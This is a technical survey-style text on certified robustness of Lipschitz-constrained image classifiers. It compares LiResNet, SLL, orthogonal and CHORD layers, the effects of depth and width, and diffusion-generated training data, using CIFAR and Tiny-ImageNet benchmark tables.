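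In the worst case, the 1/√L scaling does not keep the signal from growing with depth. If every branch's output pointed in the same direction as the signal, each block could multiply the signal's length by 1 + 1/√L, so 12 blocks would multiply it by up to 21 and 36 blocks by up to 257. LiResNet therefore also needs GloRo's penalty on the Lipschitz bound.

### Why the same function trains differently

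A plain convolution can compute the same function as the linear residual block, but the two train differently because small weights affect them differently. A residual block with small weights is close to the identity, so it passes signals and gradients on almost unchanged, whereas a plain convolution with small weights shrinks both.

Dividing by the spectral norm would only partly fix a plain convolution. A large square matrix of independent random weights stretches vectors by up to about twice the typical amount, so after the division such a layer halves the length of a typical vector. Twelve of these layers leave 1/4,096 of the length, and 18 leave 1/262,144. Training can make the layers more nearly orthogonal, but in a deep stack the gradient needed to do this has also shrunk.

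LiResNet's designers describe its block as a convolution rewritten to stay trainable at large depth. DiracNet and RepVGG, two earlier designs for ordinary image classifiers, used the same kind of rewriting to make optimisation easier. LiResNet also uses it to get a tight Lipschitz bound.

### Three kinds of block compared

To separate the effect of the block from that of the training method, the designers trained three kinds of network that differed only in their backbone blocks. All had 256 channels and used GloRo and the EMMA loss. Each block in the plain network had one 3 × 3 convolution, while each block in the ordinary residual network had a skip connection and a branch of two convolutions. Each ordinary residual block started with β at zero, so it initially output its input unchanged, because this worked best for these blocks.

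The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | Blocks | Plain (%) | Ordinary residual (%) | LiResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0 (77.9) | 60.3 (74.2) | 65.5 (79.9) |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2 (72.5) | 60.0 (74.0) | 66.3 (80.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | no convergence | 60.1 (73.9) | 66.6 (81.0) |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5 (51.8) | 33.5 (48.4) | 37.2 (53.6) |
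| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0 (50.6) | 33.5 (48.1) | 37.8 (54.2) |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | no convergence | 33.6 (48.2) | 38.0 (54.3) |

Only LiResNet improved with depth. The plain network declined on CIFAR-100 as it had on CIFAR-10, losing 1.5 points between 6 and 12 blocks, and its training again failed at 18. LiResNet's designers write that the ordinary residual network's performance also decreases with depth, but it barely changed, staying within 0.3 points of its 6-block result on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100.

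A skip connection is not enough for added depth to raise certified accuracy. It made the ordinary residual network trainable at 18 blocks, where the plain network failed. But at 6 blocks, the residual network's certified and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 were both 3.7 points lower than the plain network's, even though its backbone had twice as many convolutions. This would be expected if the penalty on a loose bound forced the residual branches to stay small. Confirming that would require measuring the branches after training, but the published tables contain only accuracies.

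LiResNet's lead over the plain network on CIFAR-10 grew from 1.5 points at 6 blocks to 7.1 at 12, mostly because the plain network got worse. LiResNet improved by only 0.8 points. The linear block's advantage was modest at 6 blocks, where the plain network still trains well, and was only 0.7 points on CIFAR-100.

A smaller experiment tested the same idea in transformers, which alternate layers that mix information between image positions with feed-forward layers that process each position separately. The feed-forward layer is an ordinary residual block, so it has the same loose bound. In a 12-block network that mixed positions with fixed learned weights, replacing this layer with a linear residual version raised certified accuracy from 62.6% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.7% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100. Both networks still had lower certified accuracy than LiResNet.

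### From 6 to 36 blocks

The designers then made LiResNet deeper, still with 256 channels and the EMMA loss. Certified accuracy at 36/255, with clean accuracy in brackets, was:

| Blocks | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.5 (79.9) | 37.2 (53.6) | 29.8 (43.1) |
| 12 | 66.3 (80.4) | 37.8 (54.2) | 30.3 (43.6) |
| 18 | 66.6 (81.0) | 38.0 (54.3) | 30.6 (43.9) |
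| 24 | 66.8 (81.2) | 38.2 (55.0) | 30.7 (44.2) |
| 30 | 66.9 (81.3) | 38.4 (54.9) | 30.6 (44.2) |
| 36 | 66.9 (81.2) | 38.3 (55.0) | 30.4 (44.3) |

Going from 6 blocks to the best depth raises certified accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. At least half of the gain comes from going from 6 to 12 blocks. Certified accuracy peaks near 24 blocks on Tiny-ImageNet and stops rising at about 30 on the other two datasets. Going from 6 to 36 blocks increases the number of backbone weights from 3.5 million to 21 million.

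The exact position of each peak is uncertain, because a difference of 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 is 10 test images and the table gives no spread over repeated runs. The overall pattern is more reliable, because three datasets show the same steady rise and flattening.

Counting its stem, neck and head, LiResNet has 10 layers with 6 blocks and 40 layers with 36 blocks. The orthogonal LOT networks of Xu and colleagues gained 1.4 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 10 and 25 layers, as much as LiResNet gained in total, but lost most of that gain by 40 layers. LiResNet started higher and kept its gain at 40 layers. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in width and training.

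On CIFAR-10, increasing depth from 6 to 30 blocks raised both clean and certified accuracy by 1.4 points. The share of test images that the network classified correctly but could not certify therefore stayed at 14.4%.

### Does a small excess in the bound compound?

In a later study of design choices for certified networks, Hu and colleagues propose that the plateau occurs because the layerwise product bound multiplies the overestimates from each block. If each block's bound is 5% too high, the final bound is too high by a factor of 1.8 with 12 blocks and 5.8 with 36. If each block's bound is only 1% too high, the factors are 1.13 and 1.43.

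Certified radii shrink by the same factor, so at 5.8 the network could certify an image to only 17% of the radius that its true Lipschitz constant would allow. Because the bound is high, training reduces the weights, and the network loses the capacity that the extra blocks should have added. Hu and colleagues describe such networks as over-regularised.

The bound on each LiResNet block is almost exact, so the excess must arise when the blocks combine. Suppose each of 36 blocks stretches one direction by 5% and leaves all others unchanged. If they all stretch the same direction, the network's true Lipschitz constant is 5.8 and the product of the block bounds is exact. If each stretches a different direction, the true constant is 1.05 and the product is 5.5 times too high. The hypothesis depends on where trained networks lie between these two cases.

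Hu and colleagues did not measure this. In one small convolutional network, Tsuzuku and colleagues calculated a product bound 1.42 times the steepest slope they could find, but a single network can't show how the excess grows with depth. Repeating the comparison in LiResNets of 6 to 36 blocks would test the hypothesis more directly, although the search can miss the steepest slope and so overstate the excess.

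The depth series offers indirect evidence. If certificates became looser with depth and training did not compensate, the share of correctly classified images without a certificate should grow. On CIFAR-10, this share was 14.4% at 6 blocks and 14.3% at 36. On Tiny-ImageNet, it stayed at 13.3% up to 18 blocks and then rose to 13.9%. Either the certificates barely loosened, or training kept them tight but reduced the network's capacity, as the hypothesis holds. The late decline on Tiny-ImageNet may also have another cause, because LiResNet overfit that dataset easily and needed stronger augmentation.

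Exactly orthogonal blocks with MinMax activations would make the product bound tight, because the true Lipschitz constant of a stack of them equals the bound, 1, at any depth. If compounding looseness in the bound were the only obstacle to depth, these networks should keep improving as they get deeper.

SOC layers are orthogonal to within a tiny error at evaluation, yet the certified accuracy of SOC networks peaked at 10 to 20 layers and then fell. These networks also contain five layers that reduce the signal's dimension and so cannot preserve every length, but the number of such layers is the same at every depth. Something other than compounding looseness therefore limited SOC, and it may also limit LiResNet. Orthogonal blocks also cannot suppress directions that are irrelevant to the class, because they preserve every length.

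Direct comparisons of orthogonal and regularised layers give a mixed answer. LiResNet's designers report that GloRo regularisation worked better in their network than orthogonalised convolutions and cost much less. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for dense layers. They added eight of them to a LiResNet with 12 blocks of 512 channels, kept GloRo for the convolutions, and varied only the method that controlled the dense layers. All versions trained on the original images plus generated ones:

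| Dense layers | CIFAR-10 at 36/255 (%) | CIFAR-100 at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GloRo regularisation | 77.0 | 48.2 |
| Orthogonal, Cayley transform | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| Orthogonal, matrix exponential | 78.1 | 49.8 |
| Orthogonal, CHORD | 78.1 | 50.1 |

CHORD, the paper's own residual design, adds the identity to the weight matrix and then orthogonalises the sum with the Cholesky decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. The decomposition makes this step faster than in the other two methods. An epoch took 32 seconds with CHORD, 38 with Cayley and 51 with the matrix exponential.

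All three orthogonal methods give each dense layer a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, yet their advantage over GloRo on CIFAR-10 ranges from 0.2 to 1.1 points. A tight bound alone does not explain that range, so how easily training can move through the orthogonal matrices probably matters too. Hu and colleagues similarly attribute GloRo's disadvantage to training, because without an orthogonality constraint a large dense layer needs many more steps to become nearly orthogonal.

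Adding linear residual blocks that mix grid positions instead of channels to the backbone, one after every convolution, raised certified accuracy by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. Adding eight ordinary dense layers at the end of the network, controlled by GloRo, raised it by 3.4 and 2.1 points, although these layers also add eight factors to the product that bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. The 3.4-point gain on CIFAR-10 is more than twice what LiResNet gained by going from 6 blocks to 36.

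## Did wider and larger networks help where depth stopped?

Widening LiResNet raised its certified accuracy at every step from 64 to 512 channels. But for the same number of added weights, extra width helped no more than extra blocks. Adding dense layers after the convolutions helped more than either, especially when the network was also trained on generated images.

Extra width could be expected to help even after extra depth had stopped helping. If small excesses in the layerwise product bound compound with depth, adding channels should avoid the problem because it adds no factors to the product.

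### LiResNet from 64 to 512 channels

Hu, Zou and colleagues kept the backbone at 12 blocks and doubled its channels three times. Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was:

| Channels | Backbone weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.4 | 64.6 | 36.5 | 28.7 |
| 128 | 1.8 | 65.6 | 37.5 | 29.8 |
| 256 | 7.1 | 66.3 | 37.8 | 30.0 |
| 512 | 28.3 | 66.9 | 38.3 | 30.6 |

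Widening the network added a total of 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. The last doubling of width still added 0.5 or 0.6 points on each dataset, whereas extra depth had added almost nothing beyond 24 blocks. The gains from width had therefore not levelled off by 512 channels, although a later study by Hu, Leino and colleagues reports diminishing returns beyond about that point. *LipNeXt*, a different architecture, has since been scaled to between 1 and 2 billion parameters on ImageNet.

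Widening the network gained slightly less certified accuracy per doubling of weights than deepening it did. Over the whole series, the backbone's weights grew 64-fold, or six doublings, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 0.4 points per doubling. Going from 6 to 36 blocks multiplied the weights by six, or 2.6 doublings, and gained about 0.5 points per doubling.

Those averages start from networks of different sizes. Placing the width and depth results in one list, ordered by backbone weights, gives a fairer comparison:

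| Blocks | Channels | Backbone weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 0.9 | 64.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| 12 | 128 | 1.8 | 65.6 | 37.5 | 29.8 |
| 6 | 256 | 3.5 | 65.5 | 37.2 | 29.8 |
| 24 | 256 | 14.2 | 66.8 | 38.2 | 30.7 |
| 30 | 256 | 17.7 | 66.9 | 38.4 | 30.6 |
| 12 | 512 | 28.3 | 66.9 | 38.3 | 30.6 |

Doubling the depth of a network with 6 blocks of 128 channels added 1.2 points on CIFAR-10. Doubling its width instead added 1.1 points, but the wider network had twice as many backbone weights as the deeper one. Among the larger networks, one with 24 blocks of 256 channels came within 0.1 points of one with 12 blocks of 512 channels on all three datasets and had half as many backbone weights.

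Widening the network also enlarges the neck, which is mostly a dense layer. Subtracting the backbone's weights from the published totals leaves about 4 million weights at 128 channels and 21 million at 512. Adding blocks does not change the number of weights outside the backbone. Some of the gain from width may therefore come from the larger neck.

### SLL networks with up to 236 million parameters

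The largest certified networks of 2022 and 2023 grew in every direction at once. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained SLL networks in four sizes modelled on the CPL networks of Meunier and colleagues. Their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Size | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) | Radius 1 (%) |
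|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 41 | 71.2 | 62.6 | 53.8 | 45.3 | 20.4 |
| Medium | 78 | 72.2 | 64.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 23.9 |
| Large | 118 | 72.7 | 65.0 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 25.4 |
| Extra large | 236 | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |

Some later papers give the extra-large network's certified accuracy at 36/255 as 64.8%, but the original figure is 65.8%.

Increasing network size helped more at larger radii. From the small to the extra-large network, certified accuracy rose by 3.2 points at radius 36/255, 6.0 at 108/255 and 6.9 at 1. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 1.8 points at 36/255 and 2.4 at 108/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 19.5% to 23.2%, with most of the gain between the small and medium networks. The extra-large network was slightly worse than the large one at 72/255 and beyond.

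The training loss had a strong influence on these gains. Araujo and colleagues trained all four sizes with three values of the offset, the lead that the loss demands of the correct class. The table lists how many points the extra-large network gained over the small one on CIFAR-10:

| Offset | Gain at 36/255 | Gain at 108/255 | Gain at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2.12 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
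| 2.83 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 6.9 |

Using almost six times as many parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by one point with the smallest offset and by seven points with either larger offset. Certification at radius 1 requires a margin of 1.41, and a loss with the smallest offset stops widening margins not far above that. The larger network could probably have widened them further, but doing so would have reduced the loss very little. These results are direct evidence that a loss can leave added capacity unused, though the networks differ in width and dense layers as well as depth. At radius 36/255, the choice of offset mattered much less.

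Part of the gain in certified accuracy comes from tighter certificates. Under AutoAttack at radius 36/255, the small network classified 68.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the extra-large one 70.3%. That gain of 2.2 points is smaller than the 3.2-point gain in certified accuracy. At radius 1, the gain was 4.4 points under attack and 6.9 in certified accuracy. If the attacks were equally effective against both networks, roughly a third of the certified gain came from certificates that were closer to the networks' actual robustness. This is expected from Leino's argument that tight certificates need extra capacity.

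### Was it the size or the layer?

As in the CPL networks, nearly all the parameters are in the dense layers. The extra-large network has 15 dense layers of 4,096 units. Fifteen square matrices of that size would hold 252 million weights, slightly more than the published total for the whole network, so the published figures do not match exactly. The convolutional dimensions are also uncertain. Araujo and colleagues say they use the CPL architectures, but for the extra-large network they list 120 convolutional layers of 70 channels, where Meunier and colleagues list 70 layers of 120 channels. The series therefore shows that larger networks certify more images, but not whether depth or width was responsible.

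To separate the effect of layer type from that of network size, Hu, Zou and colleagues replaced the linear residual blocks in LiResNet's architecture with SLL layers, using 12 blocks of 512 channels. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 59.5% on CIFAR-10 and 30.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 66.9% and 38.3% for LiResNet. They attribute the extra-large SLL network's results mainly to its number of parameters, and much less to how it bounds the residual layers.

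Parameter count alone does not explain the control's deficit. LiResNet with 12 blocks of 512 channels has 49 million parameters and the small SLL network has 41 million, yet the small SLL network certified 3.1 points more on CIFAR-10 than the control. The placement of the parameters or the training must also matter. When Lai and colleagues made the same swap, SLL was only about one point behind, so the size of the control's deficit may depend on its training settings.

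The SLL figures are also in some doubt. Hu, Leino and colleagues found an error in the public SLL code that broke the layer's Lipschitz guarantee, and worked out a fix with its authors. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge the error and address it in an appendix. Any published figure from the faulty code would overstate certified accuracy.

### Adding capacity outside the blocks

Adding more blocks of the same kind had stopped helping, so Hu, Leino and colleagues tried other ways to enlarge LiResNet. They started from 12 blocks of 512 channels and trained every version on the original images plus generated ones, which is why their baseline is 70.0% on CIFAR-10 instead of 66.9%.

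The first change was to add layers that mix information between distant positions in the image, as attention does in transformers. Attention has no Lipschitz bound, so these layers instead apply a matrix of learned weights, the same for every image, to the 16 × 16 grid of positions. Each layer is linear and has a skip connection, so the power method can bound its Lipschitz constant as it does for LiResNet's own blocks. Eight such layers after the last convolution raised certified accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100. Placing one layer after every convolution instead did little better.

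A single mixing matrix has only 65,536 weights, while a convolution with 512 channels has 2.36 million, so these layers might have been too small. To test this, Hu, Leino and colleagues split the channels into groups, each with its own matrix. With 32 groups, a mixing layer has about 2.1 million weights, nearly as many as the convolution. They tried 2 to 32 groups and saw no great difference, so the number of added weights was not what limited this design.

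Dense layers worked much better. Adding eight layers of 2,048 units at the end of the neck gained 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, but it also added about 34 million weights, making the network roughly 70% larger. Another eight layers gained only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100.

In an ordinary classifier, large dense layers tend to overfit. Hu, Leino and colleagues argue that the limit on the Lipschitz constant keeps the network smooth enough to prevent this, so dense layers could add capacity to certified networks. They add many weights for little computation because each layer acts on a single vector, whereas a convolution acts at every position of the grid.

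### The Cholesky step in CHORD layers

The added dense layers used GloRo's penalty at first. Hu, Leino and colleagues then replaced them with CHORD layers, which are orthogonal by construction. To make a square matrix V orthogonal, they proceed in two steps:

1. Multiply V by its transpose. The entries of VVᵀ are the dot products between the rows of V. The Cholesky decomposition factors this matrix as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal.
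2. Solve LW = V for W. Because L is triangular, each row of W follows from the rows above it, and no full matrix inverse is necessary.

W is orthogonal because WWᵀ = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I. For example, if V has the rows (3, 4) and (0, 5), then VVᵀ has the rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), and L has the rows (5, 0) and (4, 3). The first row of W is (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8), and the second is [(0, 5) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8)]/3 = (−0.8, 0.6). Both rows have length 1 and are perpendicular. This matches the result of the Gram–Schmidt process, which removes from each row the part that points along earlier rows and then rescales what remains.

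CHORD applies this procedure to I + V instead of V. When V is zero, the layer returns its input unchanged, so a stack of eight can start close to the identity and pass signals and gradients through. Hu, Leino and colleagues report that the Cholesky step typically takes half as long as the Cayley transform.

The step has so far been useful only for dense layers. Brau and colleagues' survey of orthogonal parameterisations lists a Cholesky formula for dense layers but none for convolutions. The same formula could in principle orthogonalise a convolution frequency by frequency, but every layer would then need Fourier transforms of its features. Hu, Leino and colleagues avoided these transforms because of the computation they require in large networks, and kept GloRo's penalty for the convolutions.

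The table lists the changes in the order they made them, each added to the one before. Figures are certified accuracy at 36/255:

| Network | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 12 blocks of 512 channels | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| With eight dense layers | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| With Cholesky orthogonalisation in the original neck | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| With CHORD layers in place of the eight dense layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |

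On CIFAR-10, the added weights contributed 3.4 points and orthogonalising them during training contributed 2.2. On CIFAR-100, orthogonalisation contributed more, with 2.9 points compared with 2.1 from the added weights.

The type of dense layer made less difference than having dense layers at all. In the comparison that put CHORD 1.1 points ahead of GloRo on CIFAR-10, three other layers that guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 did worse than GloRo's penalty, which reached 77.0%. AOL, which rescales the columns of its weight matrix, reached 75.4%, SLL 75.6%, and Sandwich, which places the activation between two jointly constrained matrices, 76.1%. The layers that beat GloRo on CIFAR-10 were all exactly orthogonal, while these three can shrink their inputs. On CIFAR-100, SLL and Sandwich were slightly ahead of GloRo but behind the orthogonal layers.

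GloRo's dense layers trailed SLL and Sandwich early in training and overtook them only after roughly 300 to 600 epochs. Hu, Leino and colleagues point out that the power method needs more steps to give a reliable gradient for longer vectors, and large dense layers work on much longer vectors than small convolution filters do.

These gains were much smaller without the generated images. The network with CHORD layers certified 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on CIFAR-100 when trained on the original images alone. LiResNet without the dense layers had certified 66.9% and 38.3% on the same images, so the larger network gained 2.3 and 0.7 points, compared with 5.6 and 5.0 points with generated images. The two networks were also trained for different maximum radii, so the comparison on original images is approximate.

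### Seven layers with the same training time

Published comparisons tend to favour whichever group trained the larger network for longer. To remove this advantage, Prach, Brau and colleagues gave every network in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) the same training time on one A100 GPU, either 2, 10 or 24 hours. They compared seven types of layer in a convolutional architecture of fixed depth, with the same optimiser and form of loss. The networks came in four sizes, XS to L, with 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and each size had twice as many channels as the one before. For every combination of layer, size and dataset, they tested 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay on held-out training images and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy.

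The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours. The last two columns give each layer's best result on the other datasets, with the size that produced it:

| Layer | CIFAR-10, XS | S | M | L | CIFAR-100, best | Tiny-ImageNet, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 61.3 | 62.9 | 66.3 | 65.4 | 34.9 (M) | 21.2 (M) |
| CPL | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 33.2 (M) | 20.3 (M) |
| LOT | 63.4 | 64.6 | 58.7 | – | 32.5 (S) | 21.9 (S) |
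| SLL | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 30.5 (S) | 18.8 (L) |
| AOL | 59.1 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 31.4 (M) | 21.0 (M) |
| BCOP | 58.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 31.2 (M) | 17.2 (M) |
| Cayley | 59.5 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.1 | 30.5 (S, M) | 19.5 (S) |

Width helped at first and then stopped helping. Across these three datasets, the M network beat the L network in 14 of the 18 cases where both have results. On CIFAR-10, SOC gained 5.0 points from XS to M and lost 0.9 from M to L. Because a larger network completes fewer epochs in 24 hours, these declines show which size makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, not that the largest networks have too much capacity.

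LOT is the clearest case of a larger network doing worse. It was the best layer at the two smallest sizes on CIFAR-10, but fell by 5.9 points at size M. The computation needed to orthogonalise its weights grows with the cube of the number of channels and with the area of the image grid. The L version did not fit into 80 GB of GPU memory.

For layers without this overhead, widening a network increases training time less than the added weights suggest. In ordinary convolutional networks, Prach and colleagues found that the time per epoch grew at most in proportion to the number of channels, although the number of multiplications grows with its square. A GPU performs many of the extra multiplications in parallel, whereas extra blocks have to run one after another. Doubling a network's width may therefore add no more training time than doubling its depth, and LiResNet's gains from the two were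 similar.

SOC had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and LOT had the highest on Tiny-ImageNet. On Imagenette, a dataset with larger images, CPL was clearly best. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because its accuracy was close to the highest and it used little time and memory. They suggest SOC for users with plenty of computing power.

Araujo and colleagues reported higher certified accuracy for SLL than for CPL at every radius, but they took CPL's figures from networks trained with a different loss. Prach and colleagues used the same loss for both layers, and CPL beat SLL at radius 36/255 by 1.5 to 2.9 points at every network size on CIFAR-10.

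The proposed explanation for the ranking is mainly skip connections. CPL, SLL and SOC have them built in and generally did better. AOL and LOT, which are initialized as the identity, came next. BCOP and Cayley have neither feature. SLL's weak results on the datasets with more classes fit this explanation poorly. The experiments also gave no sign that layers that can shrink their inputs suffer from vanishing gradients, since CPL is such a layer and ranked near the top.

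In the same comparison, layers with very different computational requirements reached fairly similar certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2024) suggest in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that something other than the architecture therefore limits the accuracy of all these layers. They also report that 1-Lipschitz architectures are expressive enough to overfit the training data robustly but fail to generalise robustly to new images.

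This conflicts with the finding by Hu, Leino and colleagues that LiResNet lacks the capacity to overfit even CIFAR-10. The two groups used different losses and augmentation. Prach and Lampert also usually trained their final models for 3,000 epochs, while Hu, Zou and colleagues trained LiResNet for 800, so a network that seems too small under one training setup may fit the data under the other. Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance.

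## How much does generated training data add?

Generated images have raised certified accuracy more than added depth or width has. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, they added about 3 percentage points to LiResNet and about 9 to a larger version of it, while increasing depth from 6 to 30 blocks added 1.4. In the one study that varied the number of generated images, ten million worked about as well as one million.

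### Making and mixing the images

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have only 50,000 training images each. To get more, researchers train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. They add random noise of varying strength to the training images, and the model learns to recover the originals. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and apply the model repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. A class-conditional model also receives a class label, such as "truck", so every generated image comes with a label, though the image occasionally doesn't match it.

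Hu, Zou and colleagues point out that the method uses no external data and reveals nothing about the test images, because the diffusion model is trained only on the training set.

The classifier then trains on batches that mix real and generated images. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) kept each epoch at 50,000 images, 15,000 real and 35,000 generated. An epoch therefore took no longer than with real images alone, apart from the one-off work of generating the images. Over 600 epochs, a network trained on each real image about 180 times instead of 600. It also used generated images 21 million times in total, so each image in a pool of five million appeared about four times.

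### Three points for LiResNet

Hu, Zou and colleagues added generated images to the training of LiResNet with 12 blocks of 512 channels. Certified accuracy is at radius 36/255:

| Dataset | Clean, original images (%) | Clean, with generated (%) | Certified, original images (%) | Certified, with generated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 66.9 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.2 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 |
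| Tiny-ImageNet | 44.6 | 46.7 | 30.6 | 33.6 |

With generated training data, certified accuracy rose by 3.0 to 3.2 points on each dataset. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by less than a point, so most of the gain came from certifying images that the network already classified correctly. The share of CIFAR-10 images that LiResNet classified correctly but could not certify fell from 14.4% to 12.0%, whereas added depth had left it unchanged.

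### Which networks gained most

Altstidl and colleagues tested four architectures, two of them certified for Euclidean perturbations. These were LiResNet and LipConvnet with LOT layers. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 after their longest training runs, which lasted 600 epochs for LOT and 2,400 for LiResNet:

| Network | No generated images (%) | 1 million (%) | 5 million (%) | 10 million (%) | Largest gain |
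|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, 10 layers | 63.81 | 67.75 | 68.00 | 68.07 | 4.26 |
| LOT, 20 layers | 63.63 | 68.44 | 68.66 | 68.52 | 5.03 |
| LOT, 40 layers | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 | 4.66 |
| LiResNet, 6 blocks of 128 channels | 64.14 | 66.53 | 66.34 | 66.60 | 2.46 |
| LiResNet, 12 blocks of 128 channels | 64.79 | 67.07 | 66.85 | 66.97 | 2.28 |
| LiResNet, 18 blocks of 128 channels | 64.87 | 67.39 | 67.44 | 67.56 | 2.69 |
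| LiResNet, 18 blocks of 256 channels | 65.21 | 68.05 | 68.12 | 68.11 | 2.91 |

The paper's largest gain in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 5.28 points, for SortNet, a network certified against ℓ∞ perturbations. SortNet gained more on CIFAR-100, where its certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28%. For Euclidean perturbations, the largest gain on either dataset was 5.03 points.

Depth still added little when training included generated images. Increasing LOT from 10 to 40 layers raised certified accuracy by 0.6 points without generated images and 1.1 with five million. Tripling LiResNet's depth at 128 channels raised it by 0.7 points without generated images and 1.0 with ten million. Altstidl and colleagues warn that small changes, even a different random seed, can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so the table does not show that generated images made depth more useful.

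Longer training was more useful with generated images. Without them, the 40-layer LOT network's certified accuracy was 64.5% after 200 epochs and 64.4% after 600. With five million generated images, it rose from 67.5% to 69.1% between 200 and 600 epochs. Altstidl and colleagues found that the number of epochs had the strongest effect of the settings they varied alongside the generated images.

Networks with a larger generalisation gap before the experiment gained more certified accuracy from generated images. This gap is the difference between a network's clean accuracy on training images and on test images. Within each architecture, the gain rose roughly linearly with the gap. The lines for different architectures had similar slopes but different heights, so predicting a new architecture's gain from its gap requires measuring the gain for at least one network of that type.

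SortNet is the clearest example of this relationship. Its original version uses dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting. On CIFAR-10, removing dropout widened the generalisation gap from 4.2 to 12.9 points and lowered certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4%. With generated images, the version without dropout did better, reaching 41.7% compared with 41.3% with dropout. The generated images reduced overfitting, as dropout does, but without restricting the network.

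In most of the networks, one million generated images closed nearly all of the gap, which would explain why larger pools helped so little.

### Better images, filtered

Hu, Leino and colleagues used their enlarged LiResNet, which has eight additional orthogonal dense layers (CHORD layers), to compare generated images from two diffusion models. One was IDDPM, which Hu, Zou and colleagues had used, and the other was the newer EDM. EDM's images are statistically closer to real ones. Its Fréchet inception distance (a standard measure on which lower is better) is 1.79 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.27 for IDDPM.

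They also filtered the images. A separate classifier estimated how probable each image's label was, and they discarded the 20% of images with the lowest scores. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255:

| Diffusion model | Filtered | Generated images per real image | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| IDDPM | no | 1 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| IDDPM | yes | 1 | 75.9 | 47.6 |
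| EDM | no | 1 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| EDM | yes | 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| EDM | yes | 2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| EDM | yes | 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| EDM | yes | generated images only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

The full procedure added 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100. The simplest version, which used the older diffusion model, no filter and equal numbers of real and generated images, accounted for most of this, adding 6.4 and 7.5 points. Using three generated images per real one added another 1.6 points on both datasets, more than switching to the newer diffusion model did.

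The filter weakens the claim that the method uses no external data, because its classifier was a large network already trained on 940 million outside images. Hu, Leino and colleagues retrained only the last layer on each dataset, and the classifier reached 94% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86% on CIFAR-100. The choice of which generated images to keep therefore depends on information from outside the 50,000 training images.

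The filter added 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Hu, Leino and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, because with 100 classes the diffusion model more often generates an image that does not match its label. They tested the filter only with equal numbers of real and generated images, so its effect at the best ratio is unknown. Altstidl and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their one million images at random from a pool of five million, whereas an earlier group had selected the million that a classifier labelled most confidently.

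### Easier images or more of them?

Hu, Leino and colleagues argue that generated images help, even though the diffusion model learned only from the training set, because they are easier to classify. Their evidence is that accuracy on the training images rises faster when those images are generated. They argue that a certified network uses much of its limited capacity to memorise outliers and images very close to the boundary between two classes, where no large margin is possible. Generated images make such cases a smaller share of each batch, which leaves more capacity for the rest.

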